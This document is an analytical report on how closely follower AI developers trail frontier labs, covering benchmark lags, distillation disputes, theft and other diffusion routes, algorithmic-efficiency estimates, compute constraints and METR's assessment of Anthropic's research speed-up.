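Unreleased models cause a larger and more systematic error. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress since 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented them as a response to similar data from OpenAI. One chart shows pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Another shows overall capability on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

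The charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's data also included an unreleased model from November.

On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The true capability gap was larger than these 31 points because Anthropic already had a considerably better model.

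The estimated lag in months is probably too short as well, because Raschka counted the 64 days from the public release of Fable 5.1. He notes that companies may have reached such scores earlier with private models. By the time of Kaplan's article, Anthropic had kept its August model internal for at least three months, as long as the public lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company may keep a model internal because it was an experiment or costs too much to run, so the delay alone does not prove a longer lead. The November model is stronger evidence of a longer lead because it outscored everything Anthropic had released.

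Followers also delay releases, which offsets part of this error. AISI was still waiting for Moonshot to release the parameters of Kimi K3 when it published its results in July. But leaders probably hold their models back for longer, because they have more reasons to wait. Epoch mentions safety, commercial and competitive reasons, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders.

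Anthropic's charts can't establish the true lag. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's version of the index follows Epoch's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. Few results link those benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes. The charts can show that one Claude model is better than another, but they can't reliably show how many points separate Anthropic's internal models from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

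### What a matched score leaves out

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost, and sometimes the follower's is cheaper. An attempt at AISI's simulated attacks using 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. A follower that matches an older leading model at a fraction of the price can run many more copies on the same budget.

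Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether people can use a model for real work. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, followers came much closer to the frontier in usefulness between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, even though their lag in benchmark scores stayed roughly steady.

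Ability at AI research matters most to whether a lead lasts, but public scores are least informative about it because models are nearing the limits of the tests. Anthropic reports that models went from reproducing published research results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to nearly the maximum score on the same benchmark 15 months later. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) confirms that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. If a follower reaches the top of such a test four months after the leader, the leader may have improved a great deal in those months without its score changing.

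How much a model speeds up the company that uses it depends on how the company organises the work, which tasks it still gives to people and how much computing power its AI agents receive, so even a good test of research skill would not measure the speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes that companies report the share of AI research that AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on research share and computing power would help outsiders compare leaders with followers, provided that followers published them too. They would still need careful interpretation. METR reviewed Anthropic's confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and found that much of it could plausibly be read in more than one way.

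## The routes by which AI research gains reach rivals

Followers could stay within months of the leader by learning its methods, copying what its models produce, or making the same discoveries themselves. The leader has more control over some of these than others. It can stop publishing papers, for instance, but it can't stop rivals from noticing that a new product works. Gains in AI research can reach a rival by seven main routes, and several can operate at once.

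| Route | What reaches the rival | How soon | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method, in as much detail as the developer chooses | The day the paper appears | Publishing less |
| Knowing that something works | A promising direction for research | The day of the announcement | Hiding the result, and so delaying the product |
| Staff who change employer | Methods, failed attempts and practical skill | When they start the new job | Better pay, or legal limits on moving |
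| Distillation | Some of a released model's abilities | Days to collect outputs, longer to train on them | Keeping the model from outside customers |
| Theft | Parameters, code or documents, including unreleased ones | As soon as the thief can use them | Better security |
| Open-weight release | A complete working model | The day of release | Keeping the parameters private |
| Using a released model as a researcher | Help with finding and testing new methods | The day of release | Restricting who uses the model, and for what |

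### Papers, hints and departing staff

The leading companies have largely stopped publishing how they build their main models. Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host a podcast on AI engineering, said in Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024) that outsiders still did not know the size of GPT-4, and that Anthropic published a good deal about how models work inside but nothing about how it built Claude. DeepSeek publishes much more, and leading companies can use its techniques too, so publication also spreads gains from followers to leaders.

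A rival can reproduce much of an advance from very little information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. For example, a small academic team took less than seven months to build RoseTTAFold, a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact structure or how it was trained, because DeepMind didn't publish those details until the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used roughly half the training compute.

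To close this route, a company would have to hide the result itself, which it can't do with a product it wants to sell. It can only delay disclosure by using a model internally first.

Departing staff take detailed knowledge with them. Wang thought ideas spread mainly through people who leave, and through talk at San Francisco parties among people who had studied or worked together. California does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Some staff at the French developer Mistral had helped write Meta's paper on its Llama models, and Fanelli judged that Mistral's own model was better than Llama for its size. But he also pointed out that someone with a unique idea may lack everything else needed to use it. A large training run needs specialists in algorithms, hardware and managing thousands of chips.

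Staff also move in both directions, and pay influences where they go. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably helps the leader's American rivals more than its Chinese ones, which would fit the much shorter lags among American companies.

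### Theft

Theft is the only one of these routes that can give a rival a model its developer has neither released nor sold access to. It can also give rivals trade secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

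Wang and Fanelli doubted that stolen parameters would be enough to keep up. A thief would also need matching code, and Fanelli estimated that running a single copy of GPT-4 took 43 of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so anyone who stole it in 2024 would have had a two-year-old model and little idea of how to train its successor. Fanelli compared this with the Soviet chip industry, which copied Western products without mastering the process behind them and quickly fell behind again.

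That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. GPT-4 could not do much AI research, but someone who stole an unreleased model from late 2026 could use it to work on a successor.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of catching up is DeepSeek's answer to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The accompanying announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), stated that the company had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

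Rivals therefore knew which approach worked and roughly how much it helped, but they did not know the algorithm, the reward rules or the training questions, because OpenAI had not described them. The company cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's full reasoning.

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. Its researchers had published a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model whose base version became the starting point for R1.

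R1 followed in January 2025, with its parameters and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone. It worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, which came from a field such as mathematics or coding where a program can check the result.
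2. The program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a set format. It paid no attention to the reasoning in between.
3. GRPO compared each answer with the other 15, using the formula advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard for it. GRPO saves computing power by doing without the second large model that an older algorithm, PPO, needs to estimate how well an answer is going.

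DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent, above the figure OpenAI had announced for o1 in September.

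*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, this version disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek has described the number and kinds of training questions but has not published the training data. Other developers could still learn far more from the paper than from what OpenAI had disclosed. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought it might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to then.

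Whether DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI remains disputed. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but say DeepSeek did not add them on purpose.

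Sun found the denial as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain it was true, but he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Copying could still have happened even if it wasn't needed.

The American government renewed the accusation in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies say DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. But most of the source models they list came out after R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so they could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were available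 in time for the original R1.

The four months between the two releases are also only a rough measure of how fast the gain spread, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and DeepSeek may have started work before the announcement. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's analysis mentions a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. If the claim is true, a strong rival needed little more than the news that reinforcement learning worked at this scale.

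### The dispute over distillation

Beyond the reasoning breakthrough, there is a larger dispute over how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three of them of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic claimed that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

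Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build. He accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not consider distillation crucial. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. And in large-scale reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so the follower must run that stage itself.

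The September advisory takes the opposite view, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of the three companies that Anthropic accused and of Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). The agencies infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which extracted billions of tokens. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

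Independent evidence suggests that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. But this doesn't establish how much better the resulting models are. Lambert's maximum of 400 billion tokens would be under 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3's base version. A small amount of well-chosen data can still have a large effect late in training, so token counts can't settle the question.

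Timing is a better test, at least for single models. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that Fable 5 came too late to influence K3 much. Both could be true if Moonshot collected the data but could use it only in the last stages of training. Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data, such as advanced physics.

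Others who follow Chinese AI also doubt that distillation explains most of the catch-up. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says outputs from frontier models are a fantastic starting point for teaching a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it, and points to the talent and resources China devotes to AI. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that cutting off access to frontier models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

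Most of those involved have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation in arguing for chip export controls, while Lambert builds open models. The evidence best supports a middle position, in which distillation saves followers time and money but only developers that are already capable can use it well. Imitating manufactured products also depended heavily on the imitator's own expertise.

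### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

Epoch AI's analysis of April 2026 gives rough estimates for several of these routes. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company in the position of MiniMax or Zhipu can try to invent better methods than the leader's, reproduce the leader's methods, or use the leader's models. Any of these helps the smaller company catch up only if it gains more than the leader does. If a new method makes both companies' training twice as efficient, for example, the tenfold difference remains.

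Epoch thinks invention fails this test. Trying out ideas takes computing power, and the companies with the most of it produced the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the first reasoning models, though a shortage of computing power does encourage efficient methods such as GRPO.

Reproducing methods helps more, though probably not ten times more. One estimate from other industries is that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency, but the effect is small compared with a tenfold shortage. Some delay is also unavoidable, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months for a training run, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final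 training runs, so learning from others evidently doesn't spare them most of the experimental work.

Epoch considers distillation the most helpful of the three, and tentatively estimates that it makes training several times more efficient. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On one mathematics benchmark, these models matched others that had used at least hundreds of times as much initial training compute, but on a test of graduate-level science the difference was only several-fold. The benefit was also smaller for smaller models. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

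If distillation makes training four times as efficient, a follower with one-tenth of the leader's computing power can train as if it had four-tenths. That is consistent with followers staying close without overtaking. It also means that if followers lost access to the leader's models, they would probably fall further behind but would not drop out of the race.

### When the rival's model does the research

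Followers can run an open-weight model, alter it, or train their own models on its outputs. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. Leaders' home countries can benefit too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling. It could do so legally, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. A developer can keep its next model private, as Meta and Alibaba have sometimes done, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

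The last route is to use a rival's model as a researcher, putting it to work on the follower's own code and experiments. This requires neither the rival's secrets nor training on the model's outputs. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and improve software for internal use. Toner and colleagues divide AI development into four levels, and this work belongs to the lowest, engineering, so it is weak evidence for the higher ones. But models are progressing to the higher levels. MiniMax and Moonshot also concentrated their distillation on coding and the use of software tools, the skills an AI research agent needs most.

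This route matters more for self-improvement than the others because it spreads the means of research and not only a result. Suppose two companies each make one unit of research progress a month, until the leader builds a model that doubles its speed. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 units and the follower 12. If the follower learns a single finding worth three units, its total rises to 15. If it can instead buy the leader's model after three months, and the model doubles its speed too, it makes three units in the first three months and 18 in the other nine, for a total of 21.

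A finding helps a follower once and loses value as the leader moves on, but a model can keep producing findings, including ones suited to the follower's own chips and data. The follower can also use the model to speed up the other routes, for instance by having it read published papers or test many guesses about how a rival achieved a result.

The example understates the leader's advantage. By the time the leader sells a model, it will usually have a better one in-house, and it can run more copies because it has more chips. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with little could widen.

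A leader can narrow this route by restricting what it sells and to whom. Lambert considers distillation almost impossible to prevent as long as companies sell general access to their best models. The same is probably true of using the models for research, which looks much like ordinary programming. Withholding a model costs the leader revenue it needs for chips, and followers would still have the best open-weight model, which by most estimates is less than a year behind.

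## What followers cannot copy: computing power and gains that need scale

A follower that has learned the leader's methods still needs chips to run them on. Any number of companies can use the same training method at once (economists call such goods non-rival), but no other company can use a chip while it is running the leader's experiments.

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when rivals can easily imitate an invention, the profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to turn it into a successful product, such as factories, distribution and servicing. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner but lost the market within a decade to firms such as General Electric, which already knew how to sell and maintain hospital equipment. In AI the main complementary asset is computing power. The company with the most chips can keep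 an advantage even if its secrets leak, because it gets more out of each shared idea. An inventor with few chips is in EMI's position, since a rival with more chips can copy its method and run it on a larger scale.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent. Followers could rent some of the rest where export controls allow it, but they would need a great deal of money to keep pace. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

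### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency triples when a developer needs only a third as much training compute to reach the same capability. The best-known estimate of its growth comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. This figure covers only pretraining, and the data end before the first reasoning models.

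Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical method behind the ECI. Because it works from benchmark scores, it also captures improvements in the later stages of training. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain in capability from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for each model that had set a new record, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

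The weak point is k, which is based on 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold annual gain, and using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

Other figures fall within that range. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers all stages of training together.

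### Why catching up gets cheaper faster

These estimates are meant to show how much more a leader can do with the same compute. A follower cares more about how quickly the compute needed to repeat the leader's last achievement falls. That amount should fall faster, because the follower can build on what the leader has revealed and train on the outputs of existing models.

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an estimate of this catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach that score, and fits a line to the decline between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more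 weight to the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold decline a year.

One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, the next one will look like a breakthrough. This happened with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with much less compute, and nobody improves algorithms that much in a week. But when the analyst removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

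The declines for individual scores also ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, so no single average is very reliable. Newer models tend to be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. Both effects make catching up appear to take less compute than it does. MIRI forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 200-fold.

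The rate of efficiency gains matters a great deal to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If the follower learns every new method at once, it can match the leader's current model when efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln(annual gain) months. If its training compute also grows, the annual gain in the formula is multiplied by the annual growth in compute. The last column assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, close to the long-run trend for notable models.

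| Source | Annual gain in efficiency | Months to catch up, fixed compute | Months to catch up, compute growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 25 | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 | 9 |
| Epoch AI, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10-fold | 12 | 7 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 | 7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 | 5 |

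Most measured lags are between three and seven months, which fits the lower rows much better than the upper ones. Either the compute needed to catch up falls faster than the older estimates imply, or the closest followers use more than a tenth as much compute as the leader in their main training runs. In either case, a follower could not overtake the leader, because the leader can use the same methods with up to ten times as much compute.

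### Gains that need scale

The calculation so far assumes that a better method gives everyone the same proportional gain, so one that doubles the efficiency of a small training run also doubles that of a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without various improvements.

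Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, but the improvements together made it only 7.9 times as efficient. A follower that collects leaked methods one by one should therefore expect a smaller total gain than the methods' separate results suggest.

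The switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, by contrast, became more valuable with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a 29th to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, where the switch would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data gave a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total progress was about 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept increasing their compute, and much slower for those who stayed small.

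Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single invention can look like a steady stream of them in the yearly estimates, because its advantage over the old method grows as developers add compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

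A shared method can then widen the gap between two companies. In that example, compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.2 times as large. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the gap grows from tenfold to about 22-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each company's model.

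Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to exploit them. A follower without that compute could steal every new method and gain nothing. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation for the pattern, which is that developers expected their compute to grow and so had little reason to look for methods that work best at small scale. A company with few chips does have a reason to look for them, and might find more methods like DeepSeek's GRPO.

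These findings are only as reliable as the extrapolation behind them. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and a small error in the trend would change the result a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence that the effect exists, because they compare methods under controlled conditions, while in the historical data newer methods and larger budgets arrive together. But neither study covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024.

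### Who can afford to find new methods

Scale also matters for discovery, because a company that can do only small runs may discard a method that works only in large ones, unless it knows that the method worked for the leader. But not every discovery needs a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were built on. For each, it adds up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced the idea, and some of the totals are negligible. These totals leave out other researchers' failed attempts and the tests that Meta and DeepSeek ran before trusting an idea in a full-sized model, so they understate the compute a developer uses to find a good method and put it to use. Still, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can find some methods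 for itself.

A company short of computing power could find more gains if additional researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of experiments. They might identify the few tests worth running by thinking carefully, or they may soon run out of useful things to do while they wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. An elasticity above 1 means that labour and compute can largely replace each other, while one near 0 means that adding either is almost useless without more of the other.

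Two versions of the model give opposite results. The first measures research compute in operations and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes. The second measures it by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

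The two versions disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If operations become half as expensive but a frontier model needs ten times as many, an experiment near that scale costs five times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. That shift is what one would expect if compute can replace people and had become cheaper, as it did when measured in operations. It is also what one would expect if companies couldn't do without compute and it had become more expensive, as it did when measured in large experiments.

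The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that newer paper with Cunningham, and it describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

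If research labour can replace compute, a follower could make up for much of a tenfold shortage of chips by renting a strong model to do research. If it can't, the rented model will produce more ideas than the follower can test, and the leader's larger stock of chips will matter more as research labour becomes cheap.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that algorithms have contributed more to AI progress than chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply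 there notes that the claim covers only "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

Anthropic may not be typical. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. But the claim that algorithms matter most is not unusual. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress.

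Kaplan's statement is consistent with the evidence on scale. A budget just under 10^26 operations is still thousands of times larger than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so methods that need scale could be giving their full gains in these models. But the statement suggests that recent progress has not depended on ever larger training runs, and that a follower with a fairly modest computing budget could train a frontier model if it had the right methods.

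A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour, so that the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic spends that much money on computing every day or two at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. A follower with a tenth of Anthropic's budget, or about $4 billion a year, could pay for the run with less than 4 per cent of it.

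So the leader uses most of its compute outside the final training run, partly to serve customers and partly to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. This is why Kaplan can also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower with a tenth of the compute can train the leader's latest model, but it doesn't have enough to run the experiments that led to it. How far behind it falls depends on whether the leader finds new methods faster than the old ones leak.

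## Whether a company that automates its research can stay ahead

By late 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic had provided direct evidence that at least one leading company was improving its models faster than before. Whether a lead lasts also depends on how fast rivals catch up, which the assessment does not cover.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not try those models itself. METR took no payment except free tokens. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown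 calls*, add that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a stake in the result.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

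When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Another possibility is that rivals sped up less than Anthropic did. That would matter a great deal for Anthropic's lead, but METR assessed only Anthropic.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Such factors have sped up progress before. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, and warned that this acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The staff METR interviewed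 disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

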